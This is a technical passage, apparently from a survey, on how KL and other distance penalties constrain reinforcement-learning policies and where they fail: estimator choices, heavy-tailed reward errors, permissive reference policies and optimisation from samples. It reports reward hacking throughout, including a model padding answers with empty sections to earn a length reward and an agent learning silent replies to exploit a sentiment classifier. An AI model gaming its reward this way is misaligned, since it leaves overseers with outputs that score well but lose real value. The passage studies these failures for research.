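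Rules can have loopholes too. The visual-spatial model learned to leave its reasoning section empty, and when the developers added a reward for length, it padded its answers with extra empty sections. To compare methods fairly, researchers therefore have to report what the rule checks as well as whether they used a penalty.

There is also a theoretical reason to keep some KL penalty when the reward depends only on whether an answer is correct. Every policy that always answers correctly earns the full reward, so the reward does not distinguish between them. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) analyses how a KL penalty does. Suppose the reference policy solves a problem by method A 30% of the time and by method B 10% of the time, and is wrong otherwise. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and β = 0.2, the best policy uses A 74% of the time and B 25%, and is wrong 1% of the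 time. As β approaches zero, the errors disappear but the 3 to 1 ratio between the methods remains. Without a penalty, a policy that always used A would earn the same reward as one that used both methods. The penalty's purpose here is to preserve variety rather than to prevent exploitation.

### What the training program actually penalises

Two experiments with "a KL penalty" may not apply the same penalty. A program cannot add up the KL divergence over every possible answer, so it estimates it from the tokens that the policy samples. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025), in *A Comedy of Estimators*, compared two common estimates. With p for the policy's probability of a sampled token and q for the reference policy's, they are log(p/q) and q/p − 1 − log(q/p). Both have the right average. A program can subtract either one from the reward or add it to the training loss, and the choice changes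 what the policy learns:

| Estimate | Where it goes | Average effect on the weights | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| log(p/q) | Reward | The intended KL penalty | Stable, with the best scores |
| log(p/q) | Loss | None, apart from added noise | Often unstable |
| q/p − 1 − log(q/p) | Reward | A distorted penalty | Partial or complete collapse |
| q/p − 1 − log(q/p) | Loss | A penalty at each token on KL(q‖p), not the intended KL(p‖q) | Stable, with lower scores |

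In the second row, the program differentiates the loss as if the sampled tokens were fixed, and q does not depend on the policy's weights, so only the gradient of log p remains. Averaged over the policy's own samples, that gradient equals the gradient of the total probability. The total probability is always 1, so the average is zero for any β.

The last row is the version that group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) made popular. GRPO samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Shah and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics problems. They found that, at β = 0.05, switching from this version to the intended penalty improved accuracy by 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions, in relative terms. Both stable versions scored higher with lower values of β.

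A penalty was more useful when training was asynchronous, with the policy learning from answers generated by older versions of itself. Large training runs often work this way to save time. In Shah and colleagues' tests, asynchronous runs became unstable without a penalty, and either stable version of the penalty prevented the instability at β = 0.005. The rewards came from rules, so the penalty was again correcting a problem with the training process rather than the reward.

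### Why a stronger penalty did not prevent a decline

Performance can also fall when the reward is correct. In *ARMOR*, Huang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen mathematics model with DAPO and no penalty. Accuracy on the training questions kept rising, but accuracy on AIME24, a set of competition problems kept for validation, peaked after 140 steps and then fell. The rule for a correct answer was the same for both sets of questions. The policy had learned habits that worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

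They went back to the best version of the policy and continued training from it with different values of β, using that version as the reference policy:

- With β at 0.001, 0.01 or 0.1, the decline came later but still came.
- With β at 1, accuracy was stable but stopped improving.

They also tried the original base model as the reference, and performance quickly deteriorated.

To find out why, Huang, Wu and colleagues measured KL divergence in both directions after 100 further steps. The usual penalty, *reverse KL* or KL(p‖q), averages over the new policy's answers, while *forward KL*, or KL(q‖p), averages over the reference policy's. Raising β sharply reduced reverse KL, but forward KL fell much more slowly and stayed large.

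The two directions of KL divergence penalise a policy very differently for losing something it could do before. Suppose the reference policy uses two solution methods equally often, and the new policy uses the second only once in a thousand answers. Reverse KL is then 0.69 and forward KL is 2.8. If the second method becomes another thousand times rarer, reverse KL stays at 0.69, while forward KL rises to 6.2. Under reverse KL, a policy can therefore lose a method completely for a small, fixed penalty. On this account, the model kept a few shortcuts that worked on the training questions and lost the methods that would have worked elsewhere.

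This account is incomplete, however. If the two methods earned exactly the same reward, the best policy under the KL penalty would keep both at 50%. The penalty fails when the shortcut does slightly better in training. Suppose the shortcut solves all the training questions and the more general method solves 90%. The best policy then multiplies the shortcut's odds by exp(0.1/β), which is about 22,000 for β = 0.01, 2.7 for β = 0.1 and 1.1 for β = 1. But β = 1 also limits learning, because it multiplies the odds of a correct answer over a wrong one by only 2.7. These values of β do not map exactly onto the experiment, because GRPO and DAPO rescale rewards within each group of answers, but the same conflict between suppressing the shortcut and learning the task remains.

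The main runs in *ARMOR* also added q/p − 1 − log(q/p) to the loss. According to Shah and colleagues' analysis, this penalises forward KL at each token, so the weakness of reverse KL cannot fully explain those runs. A second set of runs used half the squared logarithm of the ratio, which does have the gradient of reverse KL, and showed the same pattern. Both sets compute the penalty only on tokens that the policy samples, and with 16 answers per question, a step that the policy takes once in a million times almost never appears.

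*ARMOR* restores the missing answers by including one correct answer from the reference policy in each group. It also optimises a mixture of the new policy and the reference policy instead of adding a penalty. Adding the answers was enough to stop the decline, and optimising the mixture allowed further improvement. Average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks rose from 40.6% to 45.8%, though the method required generating about 25% more answers. *ARMOR* reports the version of the policy selected on AIME24, one of the three benchmarks, so the gain on that benchmark is somewhat inflated. On the other two, accuracy rose by 2.9 and 6.7 points.

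### Failures from short simulations

In offline reinforcement learning, the comparable question is whether methods without a penalty can match conservative ones. Many conservative methods run short simulations from logged states and lower the reward wherever the learned simulator seems unreliable. When these methods fail, the usual explanation is that the simulator is wrong.

In 2024, Anya Sims and co-workers found another cause, the *edge-of-reach problem*. When they replaced the learned simulator with an error-free one, existing methods failed completely. Suppose every simulation lasts five steps. Some states appear only at the fifth step, so training uses their estimated values to calculate the values of earlier states but never corrects those estimates. If an estimate is too high, the error spreads to earlier states and the policy heads for the overvalued state. A penalty for simulator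 error can hide the problem by making the policy more cautious in general.

Longer simulations reduce the dependence on these uncorrected values. If a simulation runs for H steps, the target for the first action is

r₁ + γ r₂ + … + γ^(H−1) r_H + γ^H Q

where Q is the estimated value of everything that happens afterwards. With γ = 0.99, the weight on Q is 0.95 after 5 steps and 0.08 after 256. The price is that the simulator's own errors have longer to build up.

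### Planning without a penalty

Ni, Derman and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, built a method around this idea. The method, called NEUBAY, trains 100 simulators and treats each as a possible version of the real world. It then works as follows:

1. Start from a random point in the log and choose one simulator for the whole simulation.
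2. Let the policy act until the simulators disagree more than they do anywhere in the log, or the task ends.
3. Train the policy on a mixture of logged and simulated steps to maximise its average return, with no deduction for uncertainty.

NEUBAY's policy takes the history so far as input, so during use it can adapt to whichever simulator the real world resembles. In a simple test, the log covered only one of two slot machines, and that machine paid out half the time. A policy with a strong uncertainty penalty always played the logged machine. NEUBAY's policy briefly tried the other one and stayed with it if it paid better. This is an advantage only if such trials are acceptable to the user.

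NEUBAY still involves some caution. It uses uncertainty to decide when to end simulations, and it uses the lower of two networks' predictions as its value estimate, as many online methods do. Ni and colleagues count only deliberate penalties and restrictions as conservatism, and they report that the choice of value estimate played a secondary role.

The table gives average scores on a scale where a random policy gets 0 and an expert gets 100. COMBO is the method described earlier that lowers the values of simulated actions.

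| Benchmark | NEUBAY | COMBO | Best conservative method |
|---|---|---|---|
| D4RL locomotion, 12 data sets | 80.1 | 66.8 | 83.6 (VIPO) |
| NeoRL locomotion, 9 data sets | 64.7 | 49.0 | 73.3 (VIPO) |
| D4RL Adroit, 6 data sets | 21.1 | – | 35.2 (ReBRAC) |
| D4RL AntMaze, 6 data sets | 28.9 | 22.9 | 64.9 (LEQ) |

NEUBAY does better than COMBO, but a more recent conservative method does best on every benchmark. The results depend heavily on the data. NEUBAY was among the best methods on 5 of 7 medium-quality data sets with moderately broad coverage and 5 of 11 low-quality data sets, but on only 3 of 15 medium-quality data sets with narrow coverage. In AntMaze's large mazes, where a simulated robot must reach a goal, it scored 0.0 and 0.5, while LEQ scored about 60. The logs for these mazes contain a few narrow routes, and the robot receives a reward only at the goal.

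Adding a penalty to NEUBAY gives a closer comparison than setting it against other methods. Ni and colleagues subtracted λ times the simulators' disagreement from each simulated reward and changed nothing else:

| λ | D4RL locomotion | NeoRL locomotion | Adroit, 3 data sets | AntMaze, 4 data sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80.1 | 64.7 | 42.2 | 43.2 |
| 0.04 | 79.8 | 61.5 | 33.7 | 5.0 |
| 0.2 | 80.4 | 59.8 | 34.2 | 3.2 |
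| 1 | 73.1 | 58.3 | 38.1 | 4.2 |
| 5 | 57.4 | 42.5 | 34.1 | 12.0 |

The Adroit and AntMaze columns leave out data sets on which NEUBAY scored about zero. On average the penalty helped little or did harm, but the other settings had been tuned without it, which put the penalised versions at a disadvantage. On some data sets the right λ made a large difference, such as raising the score from 54.2 to 105.8 on one of the hopping-robot data sets.

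The length of the simulations mattered more than the penalty. When Ni and colleagues ended simulations at a lower level of disagreement, so that most lasted 1 to 10 steps, the average score on D4RL locomotion fell from 80.1 to 22.5. Scores dropped to 5 or below on 16 data sets, and the estimated values were far above what the policies achieved. This failure is expected from the edge-of-reach problem when simulations are short and there is no penalty.

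All these scores probably overstate the performance a user with only logged data would get. Ni and colleagues tuned two settings for each data set by running the finished policies in the true environment, choosing the best of 15 combinations on D4RL locomotion. The studies that reported the competing scores commonly tuned in the true environment too.

### Simple baselines in offline reinforcement learning

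ReBRAC, the best method on Adroit, is also one of the simplest. Denis Tarasov and co-workers introduced it in 2023, adding ordinary improvements such as deeper networks, larger batches and layer normalisation to an existing algorithm that penalises the squared distance between the policy's actions and the logged ones. It uses no simulator or large ensemble, and on 51 data sets it gave the best results among methods without ensembles. Because ReBRAC is conservative, its success is a reason to tune a simple penalty carefully before trying an elaborate one, rather than to drop the penalty.

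ReBRAC's lead on Adroit, where a simulated robotic hand manipulates objects, comes entirely from the two pen tasks. ReBRAC scored 103 on both, while NEUBAY scored 20.8 on the pen task with human demonstrations and 91.3 on the other. On the four tasks with a door or a hammer, ReBRAC averaged 1.3.

Plain imitation of the logged actions averaged 21.5 on Adroit, slightly above NEUBAY at 21.1 and MOBILE, a conservative method with a learned simulator, at 20.8. On the pen task with human demonstrations, the logged demonstrations averaged 88.7, and only ReBRAC scored higher among the eleven methods compared.

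## Failures that a distance penalty does not prevent

A distance penalty keeps the policy close to its reference. This is enough only if small moves cannot greatly increase the proxy's errors, the reference policy is trustworthy, and the data show where better candidates are. When one of these conditions fails, a stronger penalty may limit the damage or make no difference.

### Heavy-tailed errors

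The proxy's error, e = g − f, may be small for most of the reference policy's answers but very large for a few. The errors are *heavy-tailed* if the probability of an error above t falls more slowly than any exponential, so that exp(at) P(e > t) grows without limit for every a > 0. A distribution for which P(e > t) falls as 1/t² is heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

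*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that a KL penalty does not limit the average proxy score when the proxy's scores are heavy-tailed under the reference policy. For any target M and any ε > 0, there is a policy whose average score exceeds M and whose KL divergence from the reference is below ε. The theorem also covers language models that write one token at a time, because the reward depends only on the finished text. If the tails are light, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the average score, and the possible gain shrinks to zero as the divergence does.

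The proof picks a threshold t and raises the total probability of scores above t to c/t, for a constant c. Each of these scores is worth at least t, so the average rises by about c or more. The next table works this through for errors with c = 10. It is an illustration, not a result from the paper. If the reference probability of an error above t is q and the new probability is p = 10/t, the cost is

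KL = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

| Threshold t | New probability of an error above t | KL cost if q = 1/t² | KL cost if q = exp(−t) | Chi-squared cost if q = 1/t² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 0.60 | 9.7 | 99.8 |
| 1,000 | 1% | 0.08 | 9.9 | 100 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.001% | 0.00015 | 10.0 | 100 |

In every row, the average error rises by about 10 or more. With the heavy tail, log(p/q) is log(10t), which grows far more slowly than p shrinks, so the KL divergence tends to zero. This would still be true if the constant c were a million instead of 10. The average score minus β times the KL divergence therefore has no maximum, whatever the value of β. With the exponential tail, log(p/q) grows in proportion to t and cancels the shrinking p, so the KL divergence does not tend to zero.

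If the true objective is light-tailed, the small KL divergence keeps the objective's average close to its average under the reference policy. The policy then earns an enormous proxy score with no true improvement. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. The theorem shows less harm than the name suggests, because such a policy behaves almost exactly like its reference and the user loses the benefit of training.

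Selecting candidates by their score has the same weakness. When f + e is very large and e has a much heavier tail than f, a single very large error is by far the most likely explanation. Kwa and colleagues prove that, under slightly stronger conditions, the average true value of candidates scoring above t approaches the overall average as t rises. If e is independent of f and has a sufficiently light tail, and f has no upper limit, this average grows without limit instead.

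A matching theorem holds for KL penalties. If the errors are independent and light-tailed, weakening the penalty can raise the true objective arbitrarily high.

### Whether reward models have heavy tails

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, one based on Pythia 1.4B and the other Starling 7B-alpha. They used both models to score 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and also used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The Pythia scores and Starling's scores on the Llama texts were approximately normally distributed. Starling's scores on random tokens were harder to interpret but consistent with a light tail.

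Random sampling gives little information about very rare answers, so they also searched for token sequences that Starling would overrate. A policy that produced the best sequence they found 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 from Llama and gain less than 0.03 in average reward. Best-of-n sampling with about 1.7 million samples has the same KL divergence, and if scores were normally distributed, it would pick an answer scoring about five standard deviations above the average. Exploiting this sequence would therefore be a very poor use of the KL allowance.

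These measurements suggest that the tails are light but do not prove it. The search covered a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences, and a sample of 16,000 texts is too small to reveal behaviour that occurs once in a million. Each score is also the sum of f and the error e, so the scores do not show how e alone is distributed. Kwa and colleagues consider it unusual, though possible, for two heavy-tailed quantities to add up to a light-tailed one.

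Light-tailed errors are also not enough for safety if they depend on the true value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which true values follow a standard normal distribution. The proxy is exact for candidates with true values below −1 or above 1, and has unbiased normal noise with variance 4 for the rest. A very high score is then much more likely to come from a mediocre candidate with a large positive error than from an excellent candidate. Even extreme selection therefore yields mediocre candidates, whose average true value approaches 1 as selection gets harder. The paper gives this limit as 0, which overlooks that the noisy candidates with true values closest to 1 need the smallest errors to reach a very high score.

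El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also find that the tail of the error determines whether over-optimisation is useless or harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) drops the assumption that error and true value are independent, and shows that the relationship between them also matters. In one of its examples, large errors tend to accompany poor candidates, and optimising the proxy drives the true value towards zero, faster when the error's tail is lighter. Kwa and colleagues think that dependence between error and true value best explains the decline in gold scores that Gao and co-workers measured.

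Training also may not find a bad policy even if one exists. The policies in the proof are one family among many that score well. Kwa and colleagues expect the proxy score and the KL divergence to grow together under an ordinary KL penalty, which may allow true improvement. The largest errors may also be too rare to sample. In the 1/t² example, an error above 1,000,000 has a probability of 10⁻¹², so a training run that samples ten million answers would almost certainly never draw one. It would draw about ten errors above 1,000, however, and could reinforce those.

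Kwa and colleagues think the failure is more likely when training holds the KL divergence at a fixed target. The policy can then use that limited divergence to give better answers, to exploit the proxy more often or to exploit it in more extreme ways. Once the average proxy score is very large, giving worse answers barely lowers the score and leaves more of the divergence available for exploits.

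### Stronger penalties and bounded rewards

The last column of the table shows why a chi-squared penalty is a natural reply. The same gain costs about 100 at every threshold, so moving to rarer errors does not make it cheaper. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, extend this idea to the *Rényi divergence* of order a > 1:

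D_a(p‖q) = (1/(a − 1)) log Σₓ q(x) (p(x)/q(x))^a

Order 2 gives log(1 + χ²), and the divergence approaches KL as a approaches 1. If the policy must stay within a fixed Rényi divergence, the best one gives each answer a probability proportional to

q(x) (g(x) − h)^(1/(a − 1))

when g(x) is above a threshold h, and zero otherwise. For order 2, the probability grows linearly with the score, as it does under the chi-squared penalty. For order 3, it grows only with the square root.

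Zhang and colleagues prove that, at any fixed Rényi divergence, the average proxy score can exceed the reference policy's by only a finite amount if the probability of a score beyond t falls at least as fast as exp(−t^θ), up to constants, for some θ > 0. This condition covers many heavy tails but not power laws such as 1/t². A chi-squared penalty can also fail for power laws. If the tail is 1/t^1.5, the move in the table has a chi-squared divergence of 1 at t = 10,000 and only 0.1 at t = 1,000,000. The theorem also limits only how far the proxy score can rise, so it does not guarantee any improvement in the true objective.

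Zhang and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model against a 0.5-billion-parameter proxy and evaluated the results with a stronger reward model. Like Kwa and colleagues, they note that common open reward models look approximately light-tailed. They therefore created heavy tails artificially, by raising the absolute value of each score to the power 6, 8 or 10 and keeping its sign. This preserves the ranking of answers but makes extreme scores much larger relative to the rest.

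With a KL penalty, the evaluator's score rose at first and then collapsed, while the proxy's score generally kept rising. With Rényi penalties of orders 2 to 10, the evaluator's score usually rose and then levelled off. Adding heavy-tailed noise to the rewards gave the same pattern. But all these runs used the same penalty coefficient, β = 1, and Rényi divergence never decreases as its order rises, so the higher orders also imposed a stronger penalty. Running KL with larger values of β would show how much of the difference comes from the shape of the penalty.

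A developer can also bound the reward. In these experiments, undoing the power transformation would have removed the heavy tail without changing the ranking of any answers. Kwa and colleagues agree that a bounded or light-tailed reward prevents catastrophic Goodhart, but warn that bounding can introduce its own error. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and clipped rewards would penalise a trading program no more for a ruinous loss than for a large one.

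In a training run, heavy-tailed errors would raise the average proxy score, mostly through a few answers, while the median barely changed and the KL divergence stayed small. The Hill estimator is a more formal check. It averages the logarithms of the ratios of the K largest values to the (K+1)th largest, and should give about 0.5 when the probability of exceeding t falls as 1/t². *Best-of-Tails* (2026) uses it to estimate the tail separately for each prompt. Because its rewards lie between 0 and 1, it applies the estimator to their distance from 1. The estimate depends on K, since a small K leaves few data points and a large K includes ordinary answers from outside the tail.

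Theory for learning under a KL penalty does not yet cover heavy-tailed noise. *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) proves guarantees for imperfect reward models, but it assumes light-tailed noise and leaves the heavy-tailed case to future work.

### A reference policy that permits too much

In language-model training, the reference policy is a learned model that imitates people's writing. Developers may trust those people, but the penalty measures distance from the model. *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) shows that a policy can stay close to the model and still do things that those people would never do.

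The simplest example has one action that the demonstrator never takes. Finite data cannot rule the action out, so an imitator trained on it might give the action a probability of 1%. The KL divergence of the demonstrator from the imitator is then only 0.01, which would count as a success in imitation training. A new policy identical to the imitator has a KL divergence of 0 from the imitator but an infinite one from the demonstrator. Reinforcement learning can then raise the action's probability from 1% to 10%, which increases the KL divergence from the imitator to only 0.14.

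The main theorem concerns an ideal imitator that considers every computer program as a possible description of the demonstrator. A program of L bits has a prior weight of 2^(−L), and the imitator updates these weights as data arrive. This scheme, known as Solomonoff induction, is impossible to compute, but it represents extremely careful and open-minded prediction. The argument runs as follows:

1. Take any program that has predicted the demonstrator well so far.
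2. Write a variant that behaves identically until some event that has never happened before. After the event, it acts to achieve a nearly maximal proxy reward.
3. The data cannot distinguish the two programs, because the event is not in the data. If the variant is Δ bits longer, its weight remains at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's.
4. When the event happens, the policy starts to behave like the variant. The imitator already gives that behaviour a share of about 2^(−Δ), so the total KL cost is at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ in the natural-logarithm units used elsewhere.

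The extra length Δ is the length needed to describe the reward, the event and one more number, plus a constant. If Δ were 30 bits, a KL allowance of about 21 nats would be enough for the switch, however long the policy continued afterwards. The bound does not depend on the demonstrator's behaviour.

More training data hardly helps. The events that remain unprecedented can become more complex, and so take longer to describe, but Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest unprecedented event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, which still encounter new road conditions after enormous amounts of training data.

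The theorem shows that a suitable policy exists, but it does not show that training will find it. The result is alarming only if near-maximal proxy reward is bad for the user. Cohen and colleagues argue that this is plausible for a very capable agent that could interfere with its own reward. Current language models are not Solomonoff imitators, and Cohen and colleagues say that today's systems are too weak to show this exact failure.

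### The silent teacher

One experiment tested part of the mechanism on a real language model. The agent played a teacher in a written conversation, and the Mixtral-8x7B base model served as both the student and the reference policy. After each student reply, a sentiment classifier rated how positive the reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that rating as its reward. Each conversation ended after 256 tokens.

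Cohen and colleagues had trouble tuning an ordinary KL penalty, which was either too weak to stop a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent learned nothing. They instead built a policy whose total KL over a conversation could not exceed a fixed limit. They trained three agents with a limit of 20 and four with a limit of 10, and discarded one of the four because it had not learned to get much reward.

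The agents with a KL allowance of 20 learned to send empty replies. The student then tended to send empty replies too, which the classifier rated as neutral, giving a reward of 0.5. Most of the KL divergence came from the first few turns, because once the transcript contained several empty replies, the base model also predicted more of them. The agents also switched from double to single line spacing, which fitted more replies, and so more rewards, into the conversation. With an allowance of 10, the agents learned to send empty replies less reliably.

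GPT-3.5-turbo compared the resulting transcripts and judged the teacher with an allowance of 20 better than the base model in only 11.3% of comparisons, versus 15.3% for the teacher with an allowance of 10. The teacher with the larger allowance earned more reward but was judged worse.

Most of the KL divergence accrues at the start, so a low average per token does not rule out this kind of failure. A total allowance of 20 over 256 tokens averages less than 0.08 per token. When Cohen and colleagues lengthened the conversations without changing the total allowance, silence remained about as frequent with an allowance of 10 and became more frequent with an allowance of 20, even though the KL per token had fallen. They recommend that developers think in terms of total KL.

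The experiment does not fully separate the effect of a permissive reference from that of a generous allowance. Under a KL allowance of B, a policy can show a behaviour every time if the reference shows it with probability at least exp(−B), which is about 1 in 22,000 for B = 10 and 1 in 485 million for B = 20. Some real teachers might be silent that often. Cohen and colleagues think it implausible that even 1 in 22,000 real training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly ignores remarks such as "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy with an allowance of 10 was further from real teachers than from the model that imitates them, but they did not measure this.

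A chi-squared penalty for such a switch would be much larger than the KL penalty, about 22,000 instead of 10 for a behaviour that the reference shows once in 22,000 conversations. But it would be just as large for an equally rare but excellent way of teaching. Total variation distance, half the sum of the absolute changes in probability, does worse than KL. Cohen and colleagues prove that when total variation distance is limited, the only actions that become more likely are those that maximise the proxy, even when the reference policy is perfectly trustworthy.

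This failure would appear as a burst of KL divergence early in a conversation, followed by simple, repetitive behaviour that adds almost no further divergence. Counting how often that behaviour occurs in the human demonstrations is more informative than computing its probability under the reference model.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose a more cautious reference policy. It considers every model of the demonstrator that is still reasonably likely given the data, and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them assigns. If an action has probabilities of 2%, 0.1% and 0 under three such models, the policy gives it 0. This resembles taking the minimum over an ensemble of reward models, except that the ensemble models the demonstrator instead of the reward.

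The lowest probabilities may add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the set contains the true model of the demonstrator, the imitator never gives an action more probability than the demonstrator would. A policy's KL divergence from the imitator is then at least as large as its divergence from the demonstrator, so limiting the first also limits the second. If the cut-off for keeping models is low enough, the set contains the true model throughout with probability at least 1 − δ.

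A lower cut-off keeps more models and so leads to more requests for help. Cohen and co-workers showed earlier that these requests become rare, in the sense that the cubed probability of asking, summed over all time, is finite.

Nobody can compute this imitator exactly, and Cohen and colleagues report no experiments with it. An ensemble of language models might approximate it, but Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to recommend this where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the ensemble covers every relevant explanation of the data. Even a perfect version would rule out good behaviour that no demonstrator would have thought of.

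### Functions that can be learned but not optimised

Sometimes the data do not show where the best candidate is. A simple case comes from Balkanski and Singer, in *Minimizing a Submodular Function from Samples*, published in 2017. A design is any selection S from n available parts, and the aim is the lowest cost. A hidden group of √n parts is special. If a design lacks at least one of them, its cost is

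½ + |S|/(2n)

where |S| is the number of parts in the design. If it contains the whole group, its cost is only b/(2n), where b is the number of other parts.

With 10,000 parts, the hidden group has 100. If the data are random designs that each include about half of the parts, a design contains the whole group with probability 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 10³⁰. Every measurement therefore fits the first formula exactly, and a proxy that learns this formula has no error on the training data or on any realistic test set. The proxy predicts that the empty design is best, with a cost of 0.5, but the design made of only the hidden group has a cost of 0.

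The proxy does not overrate anything here, since the empty design's true cost is 0.5. The members of an ensemble trained on these data could agree perfectly. A distance penalty cannot help either, because the hidden group looks no different from about 10²⁴² other designs with 100 parts. The search avoids exploiting the proxy but still misses nearly all of the possible improvement.

Balkanski and Singer use a more elaborate construction to prove that this can happen however the data are sampled. Their cost functions take values between 0 and 1 and can be learned from a reasonable number of samples, and a fast algorithm can minimise them if it can query any design. Yet no method that sees only a polynomial number of samples can guarantee a design whose cost is less than about ½ above the minimum. Choosing at random between no parts and all parts gets within ½ of the minimum on average, without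 using any data.

*The Limitations of Optimization from Samples* (Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer, 2015) gave the first result of this kind, for maximising *coverage functions*, which measure how much a selection covers in total. For example, a planner with a budget for k radio masts wants to cover as many homes as possible. From a polynomial number of samples, a program can learn to predict coverage accurately for all but a small share of selections. If it can query the coverage of any selection, repeatedly adding the mast that covers the most new homes achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage.

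Balkanski and colleagues prove that no method using samples alone can guarantee any fixed percentage of the best possible value. The achievable fraction is at most 2^(−Ω(√(log n))), which tends to zero as the number of options, n, grows. (Qian and colleagues misquote the exponent as √n.) The proof divides the options into good, bad and masking ones. In small selections, good and bad options have the same value. Large selections almost always contain enough masking options to cover everything by themselves. Only intermediate selections would reveal which options are good, and the data almost never include them. The limit comes from missing information, so it applies even to a method with unlimited computing time.

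These failures can also occur on smooth problems. *The Sample Complexity of Optimizing a Convex Function* (Balkanski and Singer, 2017) proves that finding a useful approximation to the minimum of a convex function can require a number of samples exponential in its dimension, even when the function is learnable.

These are worst-case results, and real problems may have more helpful structure. Balkanski and colleagues show that when every option contributes a fixed amount, a planner can estimate each contribution from random samples by taking the average value of selections with the option minus the average value of those without it. Choosing the k options with the highest estimates then gives almost the best possible result. When a selection is instead worth as much as its single best option, samples are enough to find the best selection but not to learn the function everywhere.

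### Accuracy along the search path

A proxy that is accurate everywhere would be sufficient, but few data sets can provide one. In their 2026 comparison of 25 methods, Qian and colleagues define a weaker condition, *algorithm-dependent learnability*, which requires the proxy to be within a fraction ε of the true value at every candidate that a given algorithm visits when it runs on the proxy.

For problems such as placing masts, they prove that this condition guarantees a good result from greedy search, which adds the best-looking option at each step. The guarantee gets weaker as ε and the number of steps increase. The percentages below come from their formula:

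| Largest relative error on the path, ε | Guaranteed share of the optimum, 10 steps | Guaranteed share of the optimum, 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65% | 63% |
| 1% | 59% | 31% |
| 10% | 30% | 4% |

These are guaranteed minimums, so actual results may be much better. Still, they suggest that a long search needs a far more accurate proxy than a short one.

For gradient methods, Qian and colleagues require accurate slopes instead of accurate scores. If the true function is convex and the proxy's slope is never wrong by more than ζ on the path, the final cost exceeds the minimum by at most

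(G + ζ)D/√T + ζD

where T is the number of steps, D is the width of the search region and G is the steepest true slope. More steps reduce the first term but not the second. In the leg-length example, maximising performance is equivalent to minimising a convex cost. The straight-line proxy's slope is wrong by 0.5 at the starting length of 0.5 and by 3.5 at a length of 2. With a search region from 0 to 2, the second term alone is then 7, which is no guarantee at all.

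Under this condition, a distance penalty can help because a shorter path is more likely to stay where the proxy is accurate. The impossibility results still hold, however, since accuracy on the path only preserves whatever guarantee the optimiser would have with the true function. In the hidden-group example, a search that starts from a random design and removes one part at a time has a perfect proxy at every step. It still ends at the empty design, as it would if it could query the true cost.

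Users cannot check the condition from the data either, because the path depends on the proxy and leads to unmeasured designs. Qian and colleagues state that the theory motivates their practical method but does not prove that it works. The method trains a generative model on artificial paths of improving designs, which it builds from the existing data.

Nothing during the search warns the user that the data are missing information. Held-out error is low, the ensemble agrees, and the final designs perform as predicted. To find out that much better designs exist, the user has to measure kinds of design that the data don't include.

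### Errors in the labels

A distance penalty also cannot detect errors in the measurements or preferences themselves. Suppose a reference policy gives a concise answer half the time and a padded one the other half. The concise answer is truly worth 1 and the padded one 0.8, but the annotators are impressed by length and rate the padded one at 1.3. A reward model that learns their ratings perfectly will score the padded answer higher.

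Under a KL penalty with β = 0.1, the best policy gives the padded answer 95% of the time, and the average true value falls from 0.90 to 0.81. With β = 1, those figures are 57% and 0.885. Every finite β makes the policy worse than its reference, so it is best not to train. A chi-squared penalty has the same problem because both answers are common, so a small move is enough to favour the wrong one, and more data would only confirm the error.

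*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives the general form. It writes the learned reward as a weighted sum of a true part u(x) and a spurious part s(x), with weight w on the true part. The best policy under a KL penalty is then proportional to

q(x) exp( (w u(x) + (1 − w) s(x)) / β )

A smaller β amplifies both parts and a larger β suppresses both, so no choice of β can separate them.

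The guarantee that Laidlaw and colleagues prove for chi-squared penalties does not apply to this example, because it assumes that the proxy correlates positively with the true reward, and across the two answers the correlation is −1. A developer who estimated the correlation from independent ratings would notice the problem, but one who used the same annotators again would get +1 and conclude that hardly any penalty was needed.

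Reward models make systematic errors on ordinary-looking text. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on pairs of a good answer and one altered to exploit a reward model. On average, the models scored the good answer higher in 68% to 84% of pairs. When the alteration removed expressions of uncertainty, one model scored the good answer higher only 21% of the time and another 40%, both worse than guessing. Larger models were not reliably more accurate, and the largest did worse than several smaller ones on most types of alteration. The test does not show whether these errors came from the labels or from how the models generalised.

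*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes the KL penalty as a last resort that limits the damage but "does not repair the proxy itself". It proposes correcting the reward before optimising it. But correcting a bias that all the annotators share requires outside evidence, as does correcting an error that all the members of an ensemble share.

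A bias in the annotators' preferences looks like success during training because the reward model predicts held-out preferences well, the KL divergence stays small, and the original annotators like the new answers. The clearest sign of the bias is a steady change in some simple feature of the answers, such as length or confidence, that independent users do not value.

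## Losses caused by too much conservatism

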